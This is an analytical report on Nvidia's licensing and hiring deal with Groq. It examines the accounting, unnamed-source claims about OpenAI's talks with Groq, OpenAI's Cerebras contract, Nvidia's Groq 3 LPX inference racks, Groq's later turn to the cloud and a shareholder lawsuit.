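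Nvidia could also afford to pay more than Groq's other investors thought the company was worth. The $17 billion was about seven weeks of Nvidia's profit in the year of the deal. Nvidia reported a profit of $65.3 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, and at that rate it earns $17 billion in less than four weeks. With profits that large, getting a fast inference chip a year or two earlier could easily justify the price, and so could keeping one from a competitor. The accounts don't show which motive mattered, because goodwill would be the same in either case.

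### Changes since the annual report

Nvidia has up to a year after an acquisition to correct its initial valuation, in this case until December 2026. Its accounts for the first half of the financial year show no sign that it changed the value it had assigned to the Groq deal. Goodwill rose by $293 million, which Nvidia does not explain, but smaller acquisitions can explain nearly all of the increase. In the same six months, Nvidia spent $298 million in cash on acquisitions and took over employee stock awards worth another $80 million. The total of $378 million is close to the $374 million by which its goodwill and acquired intangible assets together grew.

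Nvidia's later accounts are unlikely to show whether the deal was worth its price. Nvidia assigned the $14.4 billion of goodwill to its Compute & Networking unit, which contains its entire data centre business, and it tests the goodwill for loss of value across the whole unit. Even if Groq's technology failed completely, the unit's other profits would probably be large enough that Nvidia would not have to write down the goodwill.

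The US Securities and Exchange Commission has since begun investigating Nvidia's accounting, according to a Reuters report of November 20 cited in Tangermann's *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* (2026). The New Indian Express reported in *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) that the inquiry was in its early stages. Tangermann writes that it is unclear which issues the regulator is examining, so there is no particular reason so far to doubt the figures for Groq.

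## What unnamed sources said about OpenAI's talks with Groq

The evidence on how Nvidia's deal with Groq affected OpenAI comes from a Reuters report of February 2, 2026, which relies mostly on unnamed sources. Eight of them said OpenAI was dissatisfied with some of Nvidia's chips, but only one said the deal had ended OpenAI's talks with Groq.

### How many sources support each claim

| Claim in the Reuters report | Unnamed sources |
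|---|---|
| OpenAI was dissatisfied with some of Nvidia's latest chips and had looked for alternatives since 2025 | Eight |
| OpenAI found Nvidia's hardware too slow for tasks such as software development and AI communicating with other software | Seven |
| OpenAI had discussed getting chips for faster inference from startups including Cerebras and Groq | Two |
| Nvidia's deal with Groq "shut down" OpenAI's talks | One |
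| New hardware would eventually cover about 10 percent of OpenAI's inference needs | One |
| The problem was particularly visible in Codex, OpenAI's product for writing code | One |
| OpenAI staff blamed GPU-based hardware for some of Codex's weaknesses | One |
| OpenAI's changing product plans had slowed its investment talks with Nvidia | One |
| Nvidia approached Cerebras and Groq about a possible acquisition | More than one, number not given |
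| Groq and OpenAI discussed a deal for computing power, and investors were interested in Groq at about $14 billion | More than one, number not given |

The same people may appear in several rows. For example, the source who said the talks had ended could be one of the two who knew that OpenAI had approached startups.

Reuters does not say where its unnamed sources worked, which matters most for the claim with a single source. Someone at OpenAI would know whether the company had given up on Groq, while someone at Groq or one of its investors would know that Groq had stopped negotiating but could only guess what OpenAI would otherwise have done.

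Some sources may also have had something to gain from the report. Cerebras was raising $1 billion from investors that winter and went public in May 2026. People close to it would have benefited from a story in which OpenAI wanted faster chips and Cerebras turned Nvidia down. Groq's backers would have benefited from a story that made Groq look sought after. These possible motives make the number of sources important, though they don't justify dismissing the report.

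A few of the sources' statements can be compared with Nvidia's accounts. The sources described the Groq deal as non-exclusive, which matches Nvidia's filing, and as "all-cash", which leaves out the stock for employees. The press had already published most of these details in December, so the comparison shows little about how much the sources knew first-hand.

### The complaint about speed

The claim with seven sources also has the most support on the record. The phrase "AI communicating with other software" refers to an agent that calls a database or a testing tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, so slow text generation delays every step.

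Altman told reporters on January 30 that OpenAI's deal with Cerebras was one way to meet the demand for speed in coding, and that speed mattered less to casual ChatGPT users. Sachin Katti, who works on OpenAI's infrastructure, said the company was particularly interested in using Cerebras for coding, according to insideHPC's *Cerebras Scores $10B Deal with OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said in a joint statement with Cerebras that the purpose of the contract was faster response times, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026).

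None of these statements about coding's need for speed criticised Nvidia. The claim that Nvidia's chips are too slow still depends on unnamed sources. It is a plausible inference, though, because OpenAI had just agreed to spend more than $10 billion on machines whose main selling point is speed.

It is less clear that Nvidia's hardware caused Codex's weaknesses. A coding model can also be slow because it is large or because it writes a lot of reasoning before it answers. Reuters points out that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini rely more on Google's TPUs, which can have an advantage over GPUs in inference. But TPUs also use external memory, so if products that run on them are faster, external memory cannot be the whole explanation.

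OpenAI could also have made Codex faster on its existing GPUs by having fewer users share each one. In the earlier Rubin example, a lone user gets nearly three times the speed that each of a hundred users gets. Serving fewer users per chip raises the cost of each answer, so the complaint about speed was partly about cost.

### What the companies said in reply

Nvidia told Reuters that customers chose it for inference because it delivered "the best performance and total cost of ownership at scale". An OpenAI spokesperson said that Nvidia offered the best performance per dollar for inference. Both statements are about output for a given amount of money, where GPUs do best, so they are compatible with the complaint that a single programmer waits too long for an answer.

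After Reuters published its report, Altman wrote on X that Nvidia makes the best AI chips in the world and that he hoped OpenAI would stay a "gigantic customer", according to an updated version of the story. heise online quotes him as adding that he did not understand "where all this madness is coming from". He did not dispute any particular claim. Huang had called the idea of tension with OpenAI "nonsense" two days before the Reuters report, in response to a different report, so he was not denying anything about Groq.

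Groq and Cerebras declined to comment. The published replies from Nvidia and OpenAI don't mention OpenAI's talks with Groq. The lack of a denial is weak evidence that the claim is true, because both companies had good reason to avoid the subject while they were still negotiating an investment in OpenAI that Nvidia had said could reach $100 billion.

### What OpenAI wanted from Groq

The two sources who knew of OpenAI's discussions with startups said the discussions were about chips for faster inference. Reuters says the talks with Groq were about "a deal to provide computing power". That suggests OpenAI would have rented the use of Groq's machines, as it later did with Cerebras, which hosts the equipment itself. Reuters does not report when the talks began, how much capacity the companies discussed, what it would have cost, or whether anyone had drafted a contract.

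A large contract would have strained Groq's capacity. At 185 watts per chip, a deal for 100 megawatts, less than a seventh of what Cerebras agreed to supply, would have taken about 540,000 first-generation LPUs. OpenAI does not publish the size of its main models, but a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would need about 4,350 of those chips just to hold one copy of its weights. The Groq 3 LPU has 500 megabytes of memory, so the same model would need 2,000. OpenAI would therefore have had a strong interest in Groq's next chip as well as its current one.

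Groq would also have needed a great deal of money. Investors were reportedly interested at a valuation of $14 billion, twice what investors had agreed to in September. Reuters does not describe this interest as an offer, or say when investors expressed it or whether it depended on a contract with OpenAI. But if the report is right, Groq could realistically have turned down Nvidia's deal, raised more money, stayed independent and tried to build the capacity that OpenAI wanted.

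### Later coverage adds no second source

Several outlets repeated the claim about Groq, and some overstated its certainty. The Decoder's *OpenAI's dissatisfaction with Nvidia chips sparked Cerebras deal* states as fact that Nvidia's agreement "ended OpenAI's negotiations", without mentioning that this came from one person. It also says that Cerebras turned down an acquisition offer, whereas Reuters reported only that Nvidia had approached Cerebras about a potential acquisition. It cites no sources of its own for either statement.

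heise online writes that Nvidia "preempted" OpenAI, a word that implies a race and perhaps a motive. That is heise's interpretation. TrendForce's *OpenAI Reportedly Discontent With NVIDIA GPUs for Inference; Groq, Cerebras Gain Attention* also summarises Reuters at length but leaves out the claim that the deal shut down the talks. The senators who wrote to Huang in March used the Reuters report too, which gave the claim more prominence but no new witness.

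The Wall Street Journal separately reported that OpenAI had spent months "shopping for more efficient alternatives to Nvidia's chips", in a passage that Wccftech quotes. This lends some support to the wider story, but the passage does not mention Groq. No outlet appears to have confirmed from its own sources that OpenAI's talks with Groq ended because of Nvidia.

### How the deal could have ended the talks

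Reuters does not give its source's reasons for saying that the deal shut down the talks. It does report that Nvidia had hired away Groq's chip designers and that Groq was now concentrating on cloud-based software, changes that could explain why the talks ended.

The loss of the designers is the more convincing explanation. Groq could still run its existing machines and perhaps order more of the same chips, but it could no longer credibly promise a better chip in two years. That matters because a customer who signs a multi-year contract is paying for future chips too. Downing reported that Groq plans to install Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX racks, which suggests that it does not expect to have a competitive new chip of its own soon.

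Another, simpler obstacle was that Groq's founder and its president had both left for Nvidia. They would normally have led negotiations with a customer as important as OpenAI. Edwards, who replaced Ross, had to keep the company going with a small part of its former staff.

Groq's turn to the cloud does not fully explain why the talks ended, because selling computing power through the cloud is close to what OpenAI reportedly wanted from Groq. The difficulty would have been scale, since a company that was still rebuilding in June 2026 could not have taken on a customer of OpenAI's size in January. Groq confirmed that June that it had raised $650 million to rebuild itself as an inference cloud (Dina, 2026, *Groq’s $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia*). By comparison, Cerebras signed data-centre leases worth about $2.3 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to its quarterly report.

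Nvidia's contract could also have prevented a deal with OpenAI if it barred Groq from supplying certain customers, but nobody has reported such a term. A general ban on selling inference is very unlikely, because GroqCloud kept operating and later raised money to expand. A narrower restriction is possible, but there is no evidence for it.

Finally, OpenAI may have lost interest of its own accord. Once Nvidia had the licence and the engineers, OpenAI could expect to buy newer versions of Groq's technology from a supplier it already used. heise online concludes that an agreement with Groq "no longer makes sense" for OpenAI. According to the Journal passage in Wccftech, OpenAI later agreed to become one of the largest customers for Nvidia's new processor, which Wccftech expected to use Groq's LPUs. In that case, OpenAI lost an independent supplier and some bargaining power over Nvidia, but it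 could still buy the technology.

### Why the non-exclusive licence did not keep the option open

Formally, OpenAI had the same options on December 25 as on December 23, because Groq still owned its technology and could license it or sell computing power to anyone.

But OpenAI had asked for computing power. With only a licence, it would have had to develop the machines without most of Groq's engineers, book production at a chip factory and install the machines in data centres, which usually takes years. OpenAI wanted faster answers for its coding products much sooner.

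A licence could have been of some use to OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI commits to buying $10B+ worth of AI compute capacity from Cerebras* (2026) notes that OpenAI was already developing its own processor with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI could have tried to use Groq's designs in that processor, but that would have been a different project from the one the companies were reportedly discussing.

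The word "non-exclusive" describes Groq's legal rights. The licence did not protect Groq's ability to build and run large numbers of machines, which OpenAI's option depended on.

### Whether the talks would have failed anyway

Many commercial negotiations fail, and there is no sign that OpenAI and Groq were close to a contract. Even announced deals can stall. Nvidia and OpenAI announced an investment deal in September 2025 and expected to complete it within weeks, but they were still negotiating in February 2026.

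OpenAI was also much further along with Cerebras, Groq's closest competitor. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, said the two companies began talking in August 2025, after Cerebras showed that OpenAI's open models ran more efficiently on its chips than on GPUs, according to The American Bazaar. SiliconANGLE reports that Feldman told CNBC they had signed a term sheet, a summary of a contract's main terms, just before Thanksgiving (November 27). That was about four weeks before Groq's announcement, so Nvidia's deal cannot be what made OpenAI turn to Cerebras.

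Cerebras dates the final contract to December 2025 in its prospectus. With the contract, Cerebras issued OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. According to a later Cerebras quarterly report, the warrant expires no later than December 24, 2035. Warrants often last exactly ten years. If this one does, OpenAI and Cerebras signed on December 24, 2025, the same day that Groq announced its agreement with Nvidia. That may be a coincidence, as companies often try to finish contracts before the end of the year, or one deal may have sped up the other.

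OpenAI had other reasons to prefer Cerebras. Altman had personally invested in the company early on, and OpenAI had explored a partnership with it as early as 2017, according to SiliconANGLE. In its prospectus, Cerebras writes that OpenAI "selected us to be its fast inference solution". That could mean OpenAI compared several suppliers, but Cerebras was selling shares at the time and does not mention any other candidates.

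The Cerebras contract was also large enough that OpenAI might not have needed Groq's chips for several years. If fast chips were to supply 10 percent of OpenAI's inference computing, measured in electrical power, the contract's 750 megawatts would be enough for a total of 7.5 gigawatts. OpenAI's whole contract with AMD is for six gigawatts. The comparison is rough because a megawatt of fast hardware probably produces less total output than a megawatt of GPUs.

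However, OpenAI tends to buy from several suppliers at once. It signed with AMD while negotiating with Nvidia, and its later agreement to buy Nvidia's new processor suggests that Cerebras had not met its demand for fast inference. A contract with one startup did not rule out a contract with another, especially because OpenAI was worried about running short of computing power.

OpenAI's choice of Cerebras may even have led to Groq's deal with Nvidia, rather than the reverse. If Groq's managers learned in November or December that OpenAI was giving Cerebras its first large order for fast inference, Nvidia's $20 billion would have looked more attractive than staying independent. Nobody has reported this, but it fits the known dates.

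If OpenAI's talks with Groq were still open in December, Reuters' source is probably right that Nvidia's deal ended them. They could hardly have continued in the same form after Groq's founder, president and most of its engineers had left. The evidence that OpenAI lost a contract it would otherwise have signed is much weaker, since the terms under discussion are unknown and OpenAI had already chosen another supplier for at least part of what it wanted.

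### What Nvidia intended

Even if the deal deprived OpenAI of a supplier, that would not show that Nvidia intended it to. Reuters describes the timing, writing that Nvidia approached Cerebras and Groq "as OpenAI made clear its reservations" about Nvidia's technology. It does not say that Nvidia knew OpenAI was negotiating with Groq, and it cites no document or person at Nvidia on the company's motives.

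The report also gives a more ordinary explanation. Chip industry executives told Reuters that Nvidia appeared to be hiring Groq's key people to strengthen its range of products in a changing market. Nvidia said Groq's intellectual property was "highly complementary" to its plans. If a large customer complains that a chipmaker's chips are too slow for some tasks, one obvious response is to obtain a faster chip and sell it to that customer.

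Nvidia may have approached both startups to get fast inference technology or to deprive its customers of alternatives. A deal with whichever startup was available would have been enough for the first purpose, but the second would have required both to agree.

Cerebras declined, according to Reuters, and Nvidia went ahead with Groq alone. If Nvidia wanted to keep OpenAI from buying fast chips elsewhere, this was a poor use of $20 billion, because OpenAI already had a term sheet with Cerebras. Nvidia may not have known this, since OpenAI and Cerebras did not announce their contract until January 14. It may also have thought that reducing its competitors from two to one was worth the money.

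Nvidia later built a product from Groq's technology, which it would not have needed to do if it had only wanted to take Groq off the market. But Nvidia's managers could have valued the deal both for filling a gap in their product range and for removing a company that was trying to sell to Nvidia's largest customers. Emails or board papers from the autumn of 2025 might show how they weighed the two aims, but none have become public.

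## What OpenAI, Nvidia and Groq did after the deal

Three weeks after Groq's announcement, OpenAI said it would buy fast inference from Cerebras. Six weeks later it said it would use a much larger amount of inference capacity from Nvidia. By August 2026 Nvidia was producing racks of inference chips based on Groq's technology, and Groq planned to be one of the first customers. These decisions are stronger evidence than an unnamed source because the companies committed billions of dollars to them, but they can't show what OpenAI would have bought if Nvidia had not made its deal with Groq.

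### OpenAI's contract with Cerebras

On January 14, OpenAI (2026) announced that Cerebras would add 750 megawatts of "ultra low-latency" computing in stages through 2028. It gave no price. Bloomberg's sources put the deal at more than $10 billion, but in the prospectus for its May stock market listing, Cerebras valued the same 750 megawatts at more than $20 billion. Bloomberg's sources may have counted only part of the contract, or the companies may have enlarged it after January. The higher figure is about $27 million per megawatt and roughly 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue.

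According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI has an option to add another 1.25 gigawatts to the contract through 2030, which would bring the total to two gigawatts.

OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6 percent interest. Cerebras starts to repay the loan once it has delivered the first 250 megawatts. OpenAI may also become a large shareholder, because it has warrants for up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares. At the listing price of $185, those shares were worth about $6.2 billion, less whatever OpenAI has to pay for them. If Cerebras misses its delivery dates, OpenAI can end part or all of the contract.

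Groq was small, but so was Cerebras, and OpenAI dealt with that by lending Cerebras money. It could have done the same for Groq. But having just promised Cerebras $20 billion and lent it another $1 billion, OpenAI would have had less reason to finance Cerebras's closest competitor.

The prospectus also discloses that the contract restricts Cerebras from selling certain products and services to "certain named competitors" of OpenAI. In December 2025, Nvidia hired most of Groq's engineers and OpenAI limited whom Cerebras could supply, which made it harder for other AI companies to get fast chips from an independent maker. Some of OpenAI's competitors may have lost more choice that month than OpenAI did. Cerebras can still work with other companies, and in March 2026 it started a partnership with Amazon's cloud division, AWS, to offer its inference more widely.

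Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, presents the contract as a defeat for Nvidia. Devtake's *Cerebras files for an IPO again* quotes him as saying that Nvidia did not want to lose OpenAI's fast inference business and that "we took that from them". Feldman had shares to sell at the time. OpenAI's later purchases show that Cerebras took only part of that business.

### What OpenAI has served on fast hardware

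OpenAI began using the Cerebras machines within a month. On February 12, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) presented a smaller version of its coding model that runs on Cerebras chips at more than 1,000 tokens per second. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) presented a mode that runs GPT‑5.6 Sol, which the company called its most intelligent model, on Cerebras hardware. The mode generated up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the speed of OpenAI's Standard service. That implies a Standard speed of a little over 50 tokens per second.

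Seven weeks later, OpenAI launched another service called Ultrafast for its newer model, GPT‑6 Astra, and this one runs on Nvidia's GPUs. In *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, Harris (2026) writes that Nvidia's Blackwell generation and OpenAI's software improvements make it up to eight times as fast as Standard. DoNews' *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast服务层级* (2026), a Chinese news brief, reports a peak of 300 tokens per second.

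| Service | Hardware | Top speed, tokens per second | Speed-up over Standard | Customers at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, February 2026 | Cerebras | More than 1,000 | Not given | ChatGPT Pro subscribers and a few API partners |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol Ultrafast, August 2026 | Cerebras | 750 | Up to 14 times | A select group |
| GPT‑6 Astra Ultrafast, September 2026 | Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | 300 | Up to 8 times | API customers, eligible ChatGPT Work and Codex users |

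The three models differ, so the table is not a fair comparison of the chips. But it does weaken the idea that OpenAI could not run models fast on GPUs. The Blackwell chips are a generation old and contain nothing from Groq, and OpenAI uses them to sell a fast version of a newer model to a wider group of customers than it had given the Cerebras version. Cerebras is still two and a half times as fast on the published figures.

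Some of the slowness that OpenAI's staff reportedly blamed on GPUs came from the software that carries requests between users' computers and OpenAI's servers. While preparing Codex-Spark, OpenAI rewrote parts of that software, which cut the overhead of each round trip by 80 percent and halved the wait for the first token. It planned to give all its models the faster connection. Better software also seems to have helped on the GPUs. Philippe Tillet, who leads inference at OpenAI, told Nvidia that Astra can write high-performance kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a GPU. Nvidia published his comment on its own blog, which is unlikely to include criticism of its products.

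OpenAI wrote in February that GPUs "remain foundational" and produce the cheapest tokens for general use. This fits the estimate from one of Reuters' sources that OpenAI would need faster hardware for about a tenth of its inference.

### Nvidia's investment and the 3 gigawatts

In September 2025 Nvidia (2025) announced a letter of intent with OpenAI. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in steps, as each gigawatt went into service.

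Nvidia's confirmed investment in OpenAI is smaller than the $100 billion in the letter of intent. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, with $30 billion from Nvidia, $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank and $50 billion from Amazon. OpenAI did not mention the letter of intent or say whether Nvidia's $30 billion was a first instalment of the $100 billion or a replacement for it.

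OpenAI announced at the same time that it would use 3 gigawatts of "dedicated inference capacity" from Nvidia, plus 2 gigawatts for training. The inference capacity is four times that of the Cerebras contract in electrical power, and the difference in tokens is probably larger. Cerebras had taken the fastest part of OpenAI's inference from Nvidia, but Nvidia had kept most of the rest.

"Dedicated inference capacity" could mean ordinary GPU racks that OpenAI reserves for inference, or specialised hardware. OpenAI mentioned Vera Rubin, Nvidia's current platform, but did not make clear whether it would be used for all 5 gigawatts or only for the training part. OpenAI's phrase "next generation inference compute" sounds like something new, but it could also describe Vera Rubin's GPUs, which were the next generation at the time.

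That day, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing sources, that Nvidia would soon launch an inference system containing a chip designed by Groq, to help OpenAI and other customers build faster AI, according to Reuters. Reuters could not verify the story. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is working on a top-secret AI inference chip* (2026) gives the same account. Longport's *NVIDIA will launch a "new inference chip" incorporating Groq LPU design* also relays that OpenAI had agreed to become one of the new processor's largest customers.

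As with the Reuters report, other outlets strengthened the claim when they repeated it. Wccftech wrote that OpenAI would be "the biggest customer" and that the 3 gigawatts would "likely" come from the new product. The second statement is a guess, and the product can't supply all 3 gigawatts if OpenAI uses it alongside racks of GPUs, as Nvidia intended.

### From Groq's design to Nvidia's product

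Seventeen days after the Journal's article, Nvidia unveiled Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 LPUs, at its developer conference in San Jose. Nvidia's *Groq 3 LPX* page dates the first technical description to March 16. The Journal was right about the product, which makes its report about OpenAI in the same article more credible.

Less than three months had passed since the licence. Designing a chip and preparing it for manufacture normally takes years, so Groq had probably done most of the work on this one before the deal. This is consistent with the Journal's description of the chip as "designed by startup Groq". A customer negotiating with Groq in the autumn of 2025 could therefore have been discussing a well-advanced successor as well as the old 14-nanometre chip.

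On August 24, Nvidia (2026) announced that LPX was in full production. Nvidia states in the small print that it uses the names "Groq" and "LPU" under licence from Groq, Inc. This suggests that Nvidia did not buy Groq's chip business outright, because a buyer would normally own the chip's name.

The specifications show why Nvidia pairs LPX with GPUs. NVL72 is the Vera Rubin rack, which holds 72 GPUs.

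| | Groq 3 LPX rack | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 256 LPUs | 72 GPUs |
| Main working memory | 128 GB of SRAM | 20.7 TB of HBM |
| Bandwidth of that memory | 40 PB/s | 1.6 PB/s |
| Slower additional memory | 12 TB of DDR5 on the LPX side | Not compared here |

*A petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes. The NVL72 bandwidth works out at about 22 terabytes per second for each GPU, somewhat more than the 19.2 that Nvidia lists elsewhere.*

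The LPX rack can read its main memory, which is SRAM, about 25 times as fast as the GPU rack can read its own, but the LPX rack's memory holds less than a hundredth as much. At one byte each, the parameters of a trillion-parameter model would fill the SRAM of eight LPX racks, leaving no room for users' input.

Much of Groq's original approach survives. The compiler still plans every movement of data in advance, down to the clock cycle, so the hardware doesn't have to decide during a run which chip may use a connection. Each LPU now has 96 direct links to other LPUs, compared with 16 in the first generation. Data travels in 320-byte packets, and an LPU can send the first packet of a result while it is still calculating the rest. A hardware protocol keeps thousands of chips synchronized, because each runs on its own clock and clocks drift. Nvidia's engineers argue that this approach matters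 most when a machine serves few users at high speed, because the pieces of data are then so small that setting up a transfer can take longer than the transfer itself.

### How GPUs and LPUs divide the work

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. The attention part compares the current token with everything earlier in the conversation, which requires reading the key-value cache. The feed-forward part passes the result through a large block of weights that is the same for every user. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the weights are in the feed-forward part.

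Nvidia assigns the parts to different racks:

1. The GPUs process the user's prompt and store the key-value cache in their HBM.
2. To produce a new token, the GPUs carry out the attention part of the first layer by reading that cache.
3. They send the result, a comparatively short list of numbers, to the LPUs.
4. The LPUs carry out the feed-forward part with weights that they hold in SRAM, and send their result back.
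5. The racks repeat this exchange through the remaining layers until the token is complete, and then start on the next one.

The key-value cache grows with every conversation and differs from user to user, so it needs a large memory. The feed-forward weights have a fixed size, and the main difficulty is reading them quickly when few users share the machine. The arrangement puts each kind of data in the memory that suits it, but data has to cross between racks repeatedly for every token, so a slow connection would cancel the benefit.

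Nvidia offers two other arrangements. In the first, the GPUs can process the prompt, transfer the whole cache once, and leave all decoding to the LPUs. This avoids the constant exchange, but the LPUs need room for both the weights and the cache. In the second, the LPUs can run a small, quick model that predicts the next several tokens, while the large model on the GPUs checks the predictions together and discards the wrong ones. Checking several tokens at once lets the GPUs use each weight several times each time they read it, much as they do when they process a prompt.

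All three arrangements include GPU racks. Groq had sold its chips as a substitute for GPUs, so a customer might have needed fewer GPUs. Nvidia sells the chips as an addition to GPUs, and a customer that adopts LPX in the way Nvidia recommends therefore buys or rents more GPUs as well.

Nvidia's earlier plans offer some support for the view that it wanted to fill a gap in its product range. In 2025, before the Groq deal, it announced CPX, a different inference product for long prompts. StorageReview, a hardware publication, found it hard to see what CPX added to the Rubin GPU, which already handles prompts well. Nvidia had nothing comparable for decoding, the phase in which GPUs are weakest.

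### The measured speed and the claim of 35 times

On an LPX system running the open model Gemma 4 31B, Artificial Analysis measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second when each request included 100,000 tokens of earlier text, and 3,382 when it included 10,000. Nvidia says this is four times as fast as the nearest alternative.

The speed is impressive, but the comparison favours Nvidia. StorageReview points out that Nvidia's system was private and not yet available to customers, while the competitors' figures came from live public services. The system was also in Nvidia's own data centre. Gemma 4 is small enough for its weights to fit easily into the SRAM of one rack, so the test shows little about how the system would perform with models of a trillion parameters or more, for which Nvidia recommends splitting the work.

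Nvidia's best-known claim for LPX, made on its product page, is "up to 35x higher throughput per megawatt" for those large models. Throughput per megawatt measures how many tokens a data centre produces for a given amount of electricity, not how fast one user gets an answer. Nvidia compares Vera Rubin racks with LPX to GB200 NVL72, a rack from the previous Blackwell generation without LPUs. It assumes 400 tokens per second for each user and conversations of 400,000 tokens, and labels the result a projection.

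The comparison therefore combines two changes, newer GPUs and added LPUs. Even without Groq's technology, a Vera Rubin rack has nearly three times the memory bandwidth of the older rack. The size of the improvement also depends on the chosen speed. To give each user 400 tokens per second on such a large model, a Blackwell rack can probably serve only a few people at once, so its output per megawatt is very low and almost any improvement looks large as a multiple. At the ordinary speed of 50 or 60 tokens per second, LPUs would add much less.

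Nvidia also projects ten times the revenue. This depends on customers paying for speed, because Nvidia's model assumes prices of $45 and $150 per million tokens for the fastest services and $3 for a medium one. Patel and Nishball found few such customers in 2024. OpenAI's two Ultrafast services suggest there are more now, but one is a limited preview and the other is new, so they are weak evidence of how many.

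### Whether OpenAI uses Groq's technology

Nvidia named two adopters of LPX in August. Nebius, a cloud company, was the first and planned to offer it through its inference service, and Groq would follow. In the same round of announcements, Nvidia listed two customers for other parts of the Vera Rubin platform. CoreWeave had installed the platform's networking equipment, and SpaceXAI planned to use its central processors.

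Nvidia did not name OpenAI among the LPX customers. OpenAI may still have ordered some, since Nvidia described Nebius as the first "AI cloud" to adopt LPX, and OpenAI is not a cloud company. It mostly uses Nvidia hardware operated by other companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. But Nvidia had good reason to mention such a well-known customer if it could.

The October description of Astra Ultrafast also suggests that OpenAI was not using LPX. Astra Ultrafast involved OpenAI's newest model and the kind of work for which Nvidia had built LPX, but Nvidia credited Blackwell GPUs. LPX had been in full production for only about five weeks, so OpenAI may simply have been waiting for delivery.

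OpenAI has probably agreed to buy hardware containing Groq's technology. The evidence is a newspaper report, whose unnamed sources were right about the product itself, and a purchase of inference capacity that OpenAI announced on the same day. Neither company confirmed the agreement when announcing that purchase or LPX. There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI has used an LPU.

### The remaining Groq

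Groq spent the first half of 2026 becoming a cloud company. In June, Groq (2026) announced that it had raised $650 million and would concentrate on "a single opportunity", running other companies' AI models in its data centres. The investment firms Disruptive and Infinitum led the round, and some earlier investors reinvested. By then, Adam Winter had replaced Simon Edwards, the chief executive named in December. Alex Davis of Disruptive, who had told CNBC about the Nvidia deal, was chairman.

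Groq has almost certainly stopped designing chips, though it has not formally announced this. It plans to equip its data centres with "Groq's latest inference technology", a term it uses to include Nvidia's LPX. It described its advantage over competitors as experience in operating LPUs, not in designing them. The executives it recruited came from data centres and business software, and it did not mention a new chip of its own in any of its three announcements between June and August.

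On August 17, Groq (2026) announced another $350 million in funding at a valuation of $3.5 billion, in a round led by Disruptive with "planned participation" from Nvidia. SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding* (2026) notes that Nvidia was to join later, for an amount Groq did not specify. The Next Web's *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation* notes that the valuation is about half the $6.9 billion investors had agreed to a year earlier.

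Half its earlier valuation is a lot for a company that had lost its founder and most of its engineers, and it suggests that what remained of Groq still had value. The company reported 13 data centres and more than six million developers as users. But the $3.5 billion valuation partly reflects the $1 billion in cash Groq had raised in under three months, and it reflects the promise of hardware from Nvidia as much as anything Groq had made itself.

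Groq called itself Groq, Inc. in June and Groq LLC in August. It also described the August funding as a Series A, usually a startup's first large round, although Groq was ten years old. This looks like a reorganisation, perhaps one that put the cloud business into a new company. If so, the legal entity that owns the patents may now be different from the one that runs the data centres. Nvidia's notice a week later still named Groq, Inc. as the owner of the "Groq" and "LPU" names.

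Groq calls itself independent, and legally it appears to be, but it depends on Nvidia in several ways. In August it became an Nvidia Cloud Partner, which certifies it to build and run systems to Nvidia's designs. When Nvidia announced that LPX was in full production, Groq said it was working with the computer maker Dell to install both LPX and GPU racks. It also plans to offer clusters of Nvidia hardware for training, a business in which its own chips never competed. Groq will probably spend part of any money Nvidia invests in it on Nvidia equipment.

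This dependence makes the non-exclusive licence worth less to other companies. Groq may still have the right to license its technology to AMD or OpenAI, but its ties to Nvidia would discourage it from doing so even without a clause in the contract. It would be helping a competitor of the company that supplies its next generation of machines and is about to become a shareholder.

### What OpenAI lost

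OpenAI can still buy Groq's technology from Nvidia, which sells a newer version than Groq was selling in 2025 and can manufacture it in quantities that Groq would have struggled to finance. OpenAI could also rent LPX racks from Nebius or, once Groq's are running, from Groq, although Nvidia would profit either way.

Because of the deal, OpenAI did lose a seller that competed with Nvidia. Before December 2025, it could have used an offer from Groq to press Nvidia for a lower price, or bought LPUs to reduce the number of GPUs it needed. Nvidia now sets the price of both. The loss would have been much more serious without Cerebras, which gives OpenAI an independent source of fast inference and a way to put pressure on Nvidia.

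Groq's later size suggests how much computing it could have supplied to OpenAI. In August 2026, after two rounds of funding, its 13 data centres had a total capacity of 54 megawatts, about 7 percent of what Cerebras has agreed to deliver to OpenAI. Groq hopes to pass 200 megawatts in 2027. An independent Groq that had kept its engineers and received a loan from OpenAI might have grown much faster, as Cerebras now has to do. But for the first year or so, OpenAI could have expected much less computing from Groq than it bought elsewhere.

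## What the shareholder lawsuit alleges

On October 2, 2026, two former Groq engineers, Benjamin Serebrin and Joshua Rubin, sued over the Nvidia deal in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company-law disputes without a jury. They argue that Groq's directors effectively sold the company without asking its shareholders or trying to get the best price. Groq calls the suit "meritless" and says the deal brought "exceptional value" to investors and employees. It plans to contest the case, according to Kwon. As of early December 2026, nobody has reported a ruling, so the allegations remain untested in court.

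### Who is suing whom

The defendants are Groq's directors and one former officer, according to Law360. Nvidia is probably not a defendant. Kwon lists it as one, but Law360 specialises in court filings, and HWSW also describes a suit against Groq's board. A buyer is liable in Delaware only if it knowingly helped directors breach their duties, which is hard to prove. In *Mindbody* (2024) and *Columbia Pipeline* (2025), the state's Supreme Court overturned rulings that had held buyers liable.

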